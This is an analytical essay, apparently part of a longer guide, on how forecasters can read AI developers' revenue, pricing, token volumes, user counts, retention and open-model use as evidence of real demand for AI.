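If OpenAI alone doubled its prices, many of its customers would move to Anthropic, so it is more useful to consider both companies raising prices together. Their combined third-quarter revenue was about $27 billion and their operating losses were about $11.5 billion, using the lower figure for OpenAI. A 43% price rise would have covered those losses if customers had bought the same amount. But if each 1% rise in price cut purchases by more than 1%, raising prices would reduce revenue, and the developers would have to cut spending on training instead.

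So today's sales are good evidence that people value today's models, while the pace of training depends partly on investors. But future sales depend on continued training. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A developer that stopped training to save money would soon lose customers to any competitor that continued.

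### Flat fees, free accounts and bundles

Subscribers pay the same fee however much they use, so revenue understates growth in their usage. A flat plan could also be subsidized, in which case some subscribers would leave if they had to pay the full cost of their usage.

People often measure that subsidy against API list prices, which exaggerates it. Suppose a programmer on a $200 monthly plan uses tokens that would cost $1,000 through the API. At Anthropic's average margin, those tokens cost about $150 to serve, so the company still makes money on her, even though comparing her fee with the list price suggests an $800 subsidy. A forecaster should compare the fee with the serving cost, and watch whether the developer tightens usage limits or starts charging for heavy use.

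Flat subscription fees can distort only a limited share of Anthropic's revenue. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra notes that Anthropic's enterprise plans charge for usage at API rates on top of a fee for each account. OpenAI has far more consumer subscribers, so flat fees could distort its revenue more.

Revenue also understates use because many people use free tiers. In early 2026, OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, so more than nine in ten users paid nothing. Serving them adds to OpenAI's losses but doesn't inflate its paying customers' apparent willingness to pay, so a forecaster checking for below-cost selling should look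 at the margin on paying customers alone. At Anthropic, the free tier makes little difference to the margin. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, and including it would lower the 85% margin to about 81%.

Bundling can make reported AI revenue too low or too high. Google can build its Gemini models into its office software, Workspace. If a company pays for Workspace mainly because of Gemini and Google records the payment as office-software revenue, AI revenue is too low. If Google instead assigned part of every Workspace subscription to AI, it would count revenue from companies that never use Gemini. Cloud contracts can also make AI revenue overstate demand. A retailer that has promised to spend $5 million with a cloud company might spend the last $500,000 on Claude because it would otherwise lose the money.

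To detect bundling, a forecaster can check how many people with the bundle use its AI features, and whether customers keep paying for those features when the seller offers them separately. For cloud contracts, the forecaster can check whether customers spend as much on AI after renewal, when they can change how much they commit to spend.

### How falling prices hide growth

When prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than use. Suppose a developer sells 10 trillion tokens at $10 per million and earns $100 million. The next year it cuts the price by 80%, to $2, and sells ten times as many tokens. Its revenue is

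$$100 \text{ trillion tokens} \times \$2 \text{ per million} = \$200 \text{ million}$$

Revenue has only doubled, although customers are using ten times as much AI. At the first year's price, the second year's tokens would have brought in $1 billion. This is revenue at constant prices, and for a developer with several products it is

$$\text{constant-price revenue}_t = \sum_i p_{i,0}\, q_{i,t}$$

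where $p_{i,0}$ is the price of product *i* in the base year and $q_{i,t}$ is the quantity sold in year *t*.

The tenfold figure overstates the growth in value. Customers didn't buy the extra 90 trillion tokens at $10 per million, so those tokens were presumably worth less than that to them. They were worth at least the $2 per million that customers paid. The extra use was therefore worth between $180 million and $900 million.

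Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI made an 80% price cut in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. OpenAI's revenue still rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter. If the July cut had applied to everything OpenAI sold throughout the quarter, customers would have had to buy about 7.5 times as much, so the cut must have covered only some products.

Anthropic has published enough to correct one quarter of its revenue growth for price changes. Price reductions and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to a filing quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Adding that amount back gives third-quarter revenue at second-quarter prices. The table also shows the result of using Morningstar's industry average for the price of processing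 text, as cited by Yeni Şafak. That average fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, or about 38% a quarter if the decline was steady.

| Price correction | Fall in price, Q2 to Q3 2026 | Q3 revenue at Q2 prices | Growth over the quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | $17.0 billion | 47% |
| Anthropic's own estimate | 3.4% | $17.6 billion | 52% |
| Morningstar's industry average | 38% | $27.4 billion | 137% |

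Anthropic's estimate is the right correction for Anthropic's revenue. It raises yearly growth modestly, from 4.6x to 5.3x, though the September price cut came too late to affect most of the quarter and will matter more in the next one. The industry average price falls faster partly because customers have moved to cheaper models, including open-weight ones, which can lower the average steeply even if no seller changes a price. Applying that average to a company that mostly sells expensive models would overstate its usage growth.

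Falling prices needn't reduce total spending. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar, quoted in Yeni Şafak, thinks spending would not shrink even after a 90% price cut if usage keeps growing at its current pace. Usage would have to grow tenfold to offset that cut, so his claim depends on how quickly prices fall as well as how far.

### Price per token, per score and per task

Analysts get different rates of price decline partly because they hold different things fixed. One method picks a level of capability, such as that of last year's best model, and tracks the lowest price per token for a model that good. This method is simple because developers publish their prices, but it misses changes in how many tokens a model needs for a given task.

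The average price of a token depends on how much customers have a model read and write. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. PitchBook explains that a model reads a prompt in one parallel pass but needs a full pass for every token it writes. A customer who has Opus read a million tokens of code and write 100,000 pays $6, or about $5.45 per million tokens, while one who has it read and write 100,000 tokens each pays $12 per million. If customers shift towards jobs with a lot of reading, the average price falls even though list prices haven't changed.

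In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues instead looked at the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Their measure counts the full cost of running the test, including the extra tokens that some models use for long reasoning. Any such measure becomes misleading if developers train cheap models to do well on the benchmark, because the cost of reaching the score then falls faster than the cost of useful work.

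In August 2026, Zhu used the price per completed task, which is closest to what an employer cares about. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $1.50 and succeeds 90% of the time. The second costs 50% more per attempt but less per success, at $1.67 against $2. To use this measure, somebody has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, and it leaves out the time employees spend checking the work. Developers also rarely charge by the task, so researchers have to estimate the price. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar suggested that Anthropic start charging that way.

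Estimates of how much prices have fallen can differ by a factor of two depending on whether they use list price or cost per task. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, while the list price fell by only 20%. Both figures can be right if the new model uses about a quarter fewer tokens per task, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But these are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and customers with unusual work may save much less.

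Forecasters face a hard choice about whether to correct revenue for improvements in the models. If last year's capability now costs a tenth as much, a customer who spends the same as before on the newest model could have bought ten times as much of the old one, so the new model must be worth at least as much to them as that larger quantity. But ten times as many mediocre answers may be worth little more than the original batch, so the customer's choice doesn't prove that they gained ten times the value. The fixed-capability price measures therefore show how quickly AI becomes affordable for new jobs, but they are a poor correction for revenue. The price per completed task is better, if the tasks resemble what customers buy.

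### Suppliers that are also investors

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent computing power to it, resell Claude and compete with it. Microsoft and the chip maker AMD are also investors and suppliers, and Nvidia was set to buy $10 billion of shares in Anthropic's November offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Critics object that this financing is circular. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on that company's servers, the AI business appears to have grown although no outside customer has paid for anything.

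In this example, the $10 billion is revenue for the cloud company but not for the developer, which received it as an investment. Circular financing can inflate the developer's revenue only indirectly, by letting the developer sell below cost or by giving the investor a reason to buy its products. Given its margins, Anthropic is unlikely to be selling below cost in 2026. Purchases by investors are harder to rule out, because Anthropic doesn't name its largest customers.

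The filing mostly supports the usual reply that end customers supply the revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch report that the five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, all other customers supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue, or about $13.4 billion. Even if the five largest were all investors buying things they didn't need, the remaining revenue would be nearly ten times Anthropic's total revenue in the same quarter of 2025. About 40 million customers who each spend less than $100,000 a year supplied 26% of revenue over the past twelve months.

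End customers can depend on investors too. A start-up that sells a coding tool built on Claude might pay Anthropic out of venture capital while losing money on its own users, and a count of customers wouldn't reveal that. Some of the revenue comes from inside the AI industry. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. Spending by hospitals, banks or manufacturers that pay out of their own sales is better evidence of demand, but Anthropic's published totals don't show it separately.

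A developer's cash balance helps show how much of its computing investors have paid for. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used only about $9.4 billion of its investors' money since it was founded, while its compute bill for the previous eighteen months alone was about $16 billion. Customers must have paid for a large part of that bill. Some of the cash may reflect bills that Anthropic hadn't paid yet, since NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports that the timing of payments helped its cash flow in the first half of 2026.

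The objection has more force against OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which was paid to Microsoft. OpenAI thus owed Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, more than it earned from all its customers, and investors had to supply the difference. This makes Microsoft's cloud revenue weaker evidence of demand for AI, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from OpenAI's own revenue.

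Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are much larger than its spending so far. Mint puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. Earlier totals ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that the totals aren't interchangeable, because they come from different disclosures and treat optional spending differently. Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX contract at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the servers. Anthropic's customers have committed far less to it, with $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Sacra.

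These commitments show what Anthropic and its suppliers expect, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as demand. They can also be double counted, because cloud companies include such contracts in the future sales they report to investors. Someone who cites those sales alongside Anthropic's own growth forecasts is counting the same expectation twice. If that expectation is wrong, the losses will come at the same time. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives. Developers would then have less money for training while their sales were falling short.

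How soon that could happen depends on when the payments fall due. The amended filing of 2 November lowered the total slightly to $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months to September 2027 and about $447.5 billion due before 2031, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Anthropic's October run-rate of $81 billion would cover the first year's payments. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year, or 1.4 times the October run-rate, not counting salaries and partner fees. To meet them, Anthropic's sales would have to keep growing, but could grow much more slowly than in 2026.

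## Check revenue against tokens, users and contracts

Sales can rise because a developer has more customers, because each customer hands over more work, because the same work takes more tokens, or because tokens cost more. A forecaster can write this as an identity:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{customers} \times \frac{\text{tasks}}{\text{customer}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{task}} \times \frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{token}}$$

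Growth in the number of customers stops when the developer runs out of people and firms to sell to. Growth in tasks per customer has no such limit, and it is better evidence that AI is taking over work. Developers occasionally publish token volumes and customer counts, but those figures don't include completed tasks, so a forecaster has to infer them.

### Token volumes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), gave monthly token totals for all of Google's products in *I/O 2026*. Google's figures for tokens passing through its API appear in Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter* (2025), DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi* (2026) and Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the company's 2023 figure in a keynote that Coconote transcribed, and OpenAI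 (2025) published the October 2025 figure. The company's April 2026 figure comes from a personal blog, shimonifrah, and is much less certain. Epoch AI relays the figure for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the Doubao models.

| Developer and scope | Date | Volume as reported | Tokens per month | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, all products | May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 9.7 trillion | Pichai |
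| | May 2025 | about 480 trillion a month | 480 trillion | Pichai |
| | May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3,200 trillion | Pichai |
| Google, API only | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 300 trillion | Storyboard18 |
| | May 2026 | about 19 billion a minute | 820 trillion | Pichai |
| | July 2026 | 22 billion a minute | 950 trillion | DonanımHaber |
| | October 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 1,400 trillion | Search Engine Roundtable |
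| OpenAI, API only | 2023 | about 300 million a minute | 13 trillion | Coconote |
| | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 260 trillion | OpenAI |
| | April 2026 | 15 billion a minute (uncertain) | 650 trillion | shimonifrah |
| ByteDance, all products | early 2025 | 4 trillion a day | 120 trillion | Epoch AI |

In May 2026, Google's API accounted for about a quarter of the company's total token count. Much of the rest came from Google's own products, including the AI summaries shown above its search results. Google can raise the total by showing more of these summaries, even if nobody asks for them. The API count is better to compare with revenue because software companies pay for most of those tokens.

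Revenue per token varies even for paid tokens. OpenAI's API volume rose twentyfold between 2023 and October 2025. Its total annualised revenue rose about tenfold, from the $1.3 billion that Epoch AI lists for October 2023 to the $13 billion that Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* gives for August 2025. The comparison is rough because total revenue includes subscriptions, but falling token prices would produce this kind of gap. ByteDance's volume brought in even less. Epoch AI calculated that ByteDance's 4 trillion tokens a day would earn at most $220 million a year at list price, and thought the true figure was lower because the free app probably generated most of the tokens.

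Rankings by token volume can also mislead. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software companies access to many developers' models. Sacra notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third there in mid-August 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, although Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI. OpenRouter warns against treating token volume as a measure of requests, users or spending.

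### One task, 2,000 tokens or 2 million

Suppose a programmer uses a chat to fix a bug. She pastes in 1,500 tokens of code and error messages, and the model writes a 500-token answer, for a total of 2,000 tokens.

She could give the same bug to an agent. A model remembers nothing between calls, so the agent software sends it the whole history again at every step. Say the history starts at 10,000 tokens and the agent makes 40 calls. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens, and a file or test result adds another 1,000. Over *n* calls, with a starting history of *C* tokens that grows by *a* per call, the model reads

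$$nC + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = 40 \times 10{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times 780 = 1{,}960{,}000$$

tokens. With the 40,000 it writes, the total is 2 million. Only about 89,000 of those tokens are distinct, and the rest are the model rereading its own history. The formula grows with the square of the number of calls, so a run twice as long would use 3.6 times as many tokens. OpenAI advertises a session about a run of its coding agent, Codex, that lasted over 1,000 hours. Software for runs of that length has to summarise or drop old history.

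At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, the chat costs 1.6 cents and the agent run costs $8.64. Developers charge less for text a model has recently read. If they charged a tenth of the normal price for that text, the run would cost about $1.90. Switching from the chat to the agent run would then increase tokens a thousandfold and revenue about 120-fold, while the programmer would still get one fixed bug.

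The extra tokens had some value, because the agent found the right code and tested the answer, which she had to do herself in the chat. If that saved her half an hour, $1.90 was a bargain, but neither the token count nor the bill measures the time saved.

Reasoning and failed attempts also raise the token count. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that text even when they can't see it. If the model in the chat had reasoned for 6,000 tokens first, the fix would have taken 8,000 tokens. An agent that succeeds one time in four needs an average of four runs, or 8 million tokens, to fix a bug. A more reliable model can therefore do the same work with fewer tokens. Anthropic says its Fable 5.1 model cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25%, partly through better efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware.

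Some agents also start work without a request. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", which run all the time and watch a user's email and calendar for changes. OpenAI switched them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers and charges nothing extra until 13 January 2027. Token volume could therefore jump in December 2026 even if no customer decided to use more AI. The number of customers who keep using dots once they have to pay will be better evidence.

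Employers can encourage waste by treating token use as a sign of productivity. If a company ranks its engineers by tokens used, an engineer can climb the ranking by having agents do work nobody needs. It is hard to know how common this is, but heavy use seems to carry some prestige. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), Altman said OpenAI's heaviest user used about 100 billion tokens a month, and that he was embarrassed that someone elsewhere used more. One hundred billion tokens is roughly 20,000 times what a person could read in a month of eight-hour days.

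Useful work can take far fewer tokens than OpenAI's heaviest user consumes. Sacra reports that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens while searching biological datasets and helped identify an enzyme system whose function scientists are still investigating. OpenAI's heaviest user uses that many tokens in about an hour and a half.

Cost should eventually limit the waste. Altman called it a "huge issue", and Pichai said in May that many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year. Token use that continues under the next budget is more likely to reflect work that managers want done.

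Request counts track tasks more closely than token counts do, though one task can take several requests. Pichai said that daily requests in the Gemini app grew more than sevenfold in a year, while monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million. The average user was making about three times as many requests, which is evidence of deeper use that doesn't depend on tokens per task.

### Users, subscribers and seats

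OpenAI said on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including free users, and more than 100 million paying ones. The paying figure combines consumer subscribers with business seats, which are accounts that employers buy for their staff. According to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), OpenAI did not say how many of each there were.

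OpenAI's paying users rose from about 59 million in February to 100 million, or by 70%. The February figure adds more than 9 million business seats to the 50 million subscribers that OpenAI reported, because the 100 million includes both. OpenAI's run-rate rose from $20 billion to $50 billion between the start of the year and the end of November, so revenue per paying user went up by roughly half. Some of that increase came from API sales and advertising, so the average subscriber may not be paying more.

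Growth in weekly ChatGPT users has slowed a lot. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September and October 2026. The number of users more than tripled in the first year and rose by half in the second. It barely moved between the autumn and December, which fits the flat run-rate over the same months.

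Monthly user counts don't belong in this series. OpenAI reported one billion monthly users in June 2026, which includes people who opened ChatGPT only once that month. A monthly count is always at least as high as the weekly count, so switching from weekly to monthly counts can look like growth.

"One million business customers" has had two meanings. In September 2024, OpenAI had a million people using its paid business plans, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it reached 1 million business users* (2024). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Marks 1 Million Business Customer Milestone* explains that the million announced in November 2025 were organisations, including those that only used the API. By then OpenAI had more than 7 million business seats, according to Panto (2026), a software vendor. A forecaster who compared the two announcements would find no growth, even though seats rose sevenfold.

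Seat counts measure what employers bought, so active users are a useful check. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) reports that in June 2026 about a fifth of Codex users were knowledge workers rather than software developers. That suggests coding agents were spreading to other kinds of work, although Constellation Research thinks OpenAI published the figures to win attention back from Claude.

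Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers include consumers and businesses. They paid about $230 each over the past twelve months, close to the $240 a year that a $20-a-month subscription costs, so most of them are probably individuals.

### What customers promise, owe and use

A signed commitment is the total a customer promises to spend over the life of a contract. Minimum spending is what the customer must pay in a given period even if it uses less, and consumption is what it uses. Suppose an insurer promises $30 million over three years, with at least $8 million due each year, and uses $5 million worth of Claude in the first year. A press release would announce $30 million. Anthropic would earn $8 million that year, assuming the insurer can't carry the unused part forward. Only $5 million would be for work Claude did.

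thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay its cloud suppliers Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $252 billion "regardless of actual usage".

Anthropic's own sales depend much less on customers' commitments to spend. The $13.8 billion still to come from its customers' contracts equals less than eleven weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace. That figure was $10.8 billion in June, according to Sacra, so it has grown more slowly than revenue. Anthropic's prospectus also bases run-rate on fees from actual usage, so minimums that customers don't use shouldn't raise it. As Ehsan points out, usage-linked revenue can drop as fast as it rose, so sales will soon fall if customers stop finding the models useful.

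### What 900% retention means

Net revenue retention measures how much more, or less, existing customers spend than they did a year ago:

$$\text{NRR} = \frac{\text{latest three months' revenue from customers who were paying a year ago}}{\text{the same customers' revenue in those three months a year ago}}$$

Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers are excluded. Anthropic also leaves out subscribers to Claude Pro and Max, its flat-fee plans for individuals. Its retention at the end of September 2026 was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. In June, PitchBook (2026) had conservatively estimated only 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

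The ratio helps separate growth in spending by existing customers from growth due to new ones. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose from $1.38 billion in 2025 to $16.96 billion in 2026. If all the 2025 revenue came from customers included in the ratio, those customers spent $12.4 billion in the same quarter of 2026, or 73% of the total. Subscriptions made up about 17% of 2025 revenue, according to figures from Reuters, and excluding them lowers the estimate to $10.3 billion, or 61%. On either estimate, most of the growth came from existing customers.

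Retention is an average weighted by dollars, so a few customers can dominate it. If nine customers keep spending $1 million each and a tenth goes from $1 million to $81 million, retention is 900% even though nine of the ten spend the same as before. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue, or about $3.6 billion. In the case that would distort the average most, all five were existing customers who had spent almost nothing a year earlier, and the other existing customers would still have increased their spending about sixfold. The growth therefore wasn't confined to five companies, though a few hundred could account for most of it.

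The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Kahawatungu (2026). Nearly all of the additional 10,950 could already have been Anthropic customers. A customer whose spending grew ninefold would have reached $100,000 from about $11,000. The customer count and the retention rate therefore partly measure the same growth, so forecasters shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

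The threshold has also changed. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) said the number of accounts worth more than $100,000 in *run-rate* revenue had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. If it calculated run-rate revenue then as it does now, a customer could qualify by spending $7,700 in four weeks. The twelve-month definition is stricter, so the two sets of counts can't be combined into one series.

High retention doesn't prove that customers are giving AI nine times as much work. A company whose programmers move from chats to agents could spend nine times as much and fix the same number of bugs. A start-up that builds Claude into its own product could spend nine times as much because it has nine times as many users, each using Claude no more than before. Retention does show that thousands of customers who could have left chose to spend much more, and few of them would do that for long without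 getting something in return.

The table gives the most likely reading of each combination, along with a check that could overturn it.

| Revenue | Tokens | Customers | Most likely reading | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | Rising | Flat | Deeper use if completed tasks are rising too; otherwise waste | Requests or finished tasks per customer |
| Rising | Rising | Rising as fast | Wider use | Whether new customers stay and spend more |
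| Rising | Flat | Flat | Price effect: higher prices or a move to dearer models | List prices and the mix of models sold |
| Rising | Flat | Rising | Wider purchasing, with seats or minimums that customers barely use | Active users per seat, and renewals |
| Flat | Rising | Flat | Price effect from cuts, or heavier use under flat fees | Revenue at constant prices |
| Flat or falling | Rising | Rising | Wider use at lower prices | Whether cheap or free offers brought in the customers |
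| Falling | Falling | Flat | Less waste, more efficient models or work moving to a competitor | Competitors' volumes, and whether customers' output fell |
| Falling | Falling | Falling | Shrinking use of this developer's models | Whether competitors grew over the same months |

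## Estimate the use that never becomes developer revenue

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers pays nothing to OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers also pay nothing when they use Claude to help build the next Claude. Both kinds of use could grow enormously without adding to either company's revenue, so a forecaster needs at least a rough estimate of how much use the revenue figures leave out.

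### Open models on routing platforms

Customers usually pay somebody to run an open-weight model, but none of that money reaches OpenAI or Anthropic. They can buy machines, rent them from a cloud company, or pay a hosting company by the token. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two hosting companies, Together AI and Fireworks, have each passed $1 billion in ARR. Some open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek in China, also sell access to their own models.

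The most detailed traffic figures come from Vercel, a web hosting company whose AI Gateway connects software to many developers' models. In August 2026, open models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens, up from 13% in April, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. They accounted for only 14% of spending, while Anthropic received 64%. Infobae's *Un modelo de IA que no escribe texto se volvió el de* (2026) cites Vercel's October report, by which time open models had passed 70% of tokens and reached about a quarter of spending. Anthropic's share of spending has since dropped to about 32%, half its December 2025 level, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*.

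The gateway is not a representative sample, because it makes switching easy and so attracts customers who want to switch. A bank with an enterprise contract probably sends its requests straight to Anthropic or through Amazon, and Cadena 3's *Jev se convierte en el modelo de IA más adoptado de Vercel* notes that the data may understate use of the big developers. But the gateway also misses every model that customers run on their own machines. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) counts only four open-weight developers and values every request at list price, ignoring discounts. The shares can also change quickly. Google's fell from 24% of tokens to 11% in July alone, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek.

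Open models look much less important in the spending of ordinary companies. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices, tracks what its business customers buy. Among those that pay for AI, the share paying for a model-serving platform rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026). Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses these platforms as an imperfect proxy for open-model use. It finds that 96.4% of the firms using them in June also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The median firm using them spent $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times the median for all firms buying AI. Heavy users therefore seem to add open models alongside those companies' products, although a firm that still pays Anthropic may be paying it less than it otherwise would.

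Surveys can in principle cover self-hosting, which is missing from routing platforms' data. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) surveyed 150 technical leaders and found that open models ran 13% of enterprise workloads in mid-2025, down from 19% six months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a later survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which more than a third preferred closed models and that preference was growing. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. Both surveys predate the 2026 surge in open-model traffic.

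Download counts are weaker evidence. One download can serve a million users or sit unused on a disk, and automated systems can fetch the same model repeatedly. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) similarly argues that downloads showed developers' interest, but not that companies would use the models in production. By June, about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers were using the models in production.

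### Four months behind the best closed models

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released its open model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The lag is longer for some skills, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months.

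Open models gained traffic even though they weren't catching up with closed ones. Their lag had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Stanford HAI (2026) found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Open models probably gained traffic because they became good enough for paid work while staying cheap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. It says nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the DeepSeek model that attracted wide attention in January 2025.

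A short lag limits how long a developer can charge a premium for any one capability. Jesse Zhang, who runs the AI company Decagon, says companies try out new uses on the best closed models, then move the uses that work to cheaper open models, according to Begeek's *Anthropic garde la main sur l’argent de l’IA*. If he is right, developer revenue mostly reflects new uses and gradually excludes established ones that people still rely on.

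### Pricing the missing tokens

The shares on a platform are enough for a first estimate of the missing revenue. Let *t* be the open models' share of tokens and *s* their share of spending. As a fraction of closed-model revenue, the open tokens are worth

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \text{ at open-model rates} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{t}{1-t} \text{ at closed-model rates}$$

In August, closed models accounted for 44% of Vercel's tokens and 86% of the spending. Customers therefore spent 16% as much on open models as on closed ones (14/86). At the average closed price per token, the same open tokens would have cost 127% as much as the closed ones (56/44). The table repeats the calculation for other months. Vercel (2026) first put the April token share at 11%, and the company warns that it may revise earlier months.

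| Vercel's data | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Missing revenue at open-model rates | Missing revenue at closed-model rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | 13% | under 4% | up to 4% of closed revenue | 15% |
| June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | up to 4% | 41% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 9% | 56% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 16% | 127% |
| October report | over 70% | about 25% | about 33% | over 230% |

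To turn this into dollars, a forecaster has to decide how much of the market resembles the gateway. If all of it did, the August shares and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate of $131 billion would imply missing revenue of $21 billion a year at open-model prices, or $167 billion at closed-model prices.

The estimates are far smaller for OpenRouter alone. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that the marketplace earns $140 million a year from a fee of about 5%, so its customers spend about $2.8 billion a year on roughly 250 trillion tokens a month. If Vercel's August shares applied to OpenRouter, its open-model tokens would be worth $0.4 billion a year at open-model prices and $3.1 billion at closed-model prices.

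Together AI and Fireworks take in at least $2 billion between them, though some of that may come from other services. At open-model rates, the missing revenue outside China is therefore probably between $2 billion and $21 billion a year, or 2% to 16% of the combined run-rate. Ramp's data suggest the lower end is more likely, unless companies run open models on their own machines far more than they rent them.

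The closed-rate figures overstate what users would have paid. In August the average closed token cost about eight times as much as the average open one, and many people use open models only because they are cheap. A retailer might pay $500 to have an open model sort ten million old customer reviews, but not $4,000 to have a closed model do it.

Users who lost access to open models could also switch to a cheap closed model. In July, a token from DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price, and one from OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth. Moving from Flash to Nano would multiply a customer's bill by 2.7, while moving to the average closed-model price would multiply it by about 23. Most traffic goes to cheap models. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculates that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models that are not state of the art, and that the six models that process most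 of those tokens cost 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5.

An earlier analysis of OpenRouter by Tunguz (2025) found that even large price gaps did not fully shift demand. This finding mainly concerns customers who stayed with expensive models for important work. It might suggest that they would tolerate higher prices, but it doesn't show what users of cheap models would pay.

Valuing usage at closed-model prices is less misleading for the best open models. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and Moonshot sells the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. Many K3.1 Pro users might well pay the Opus price.

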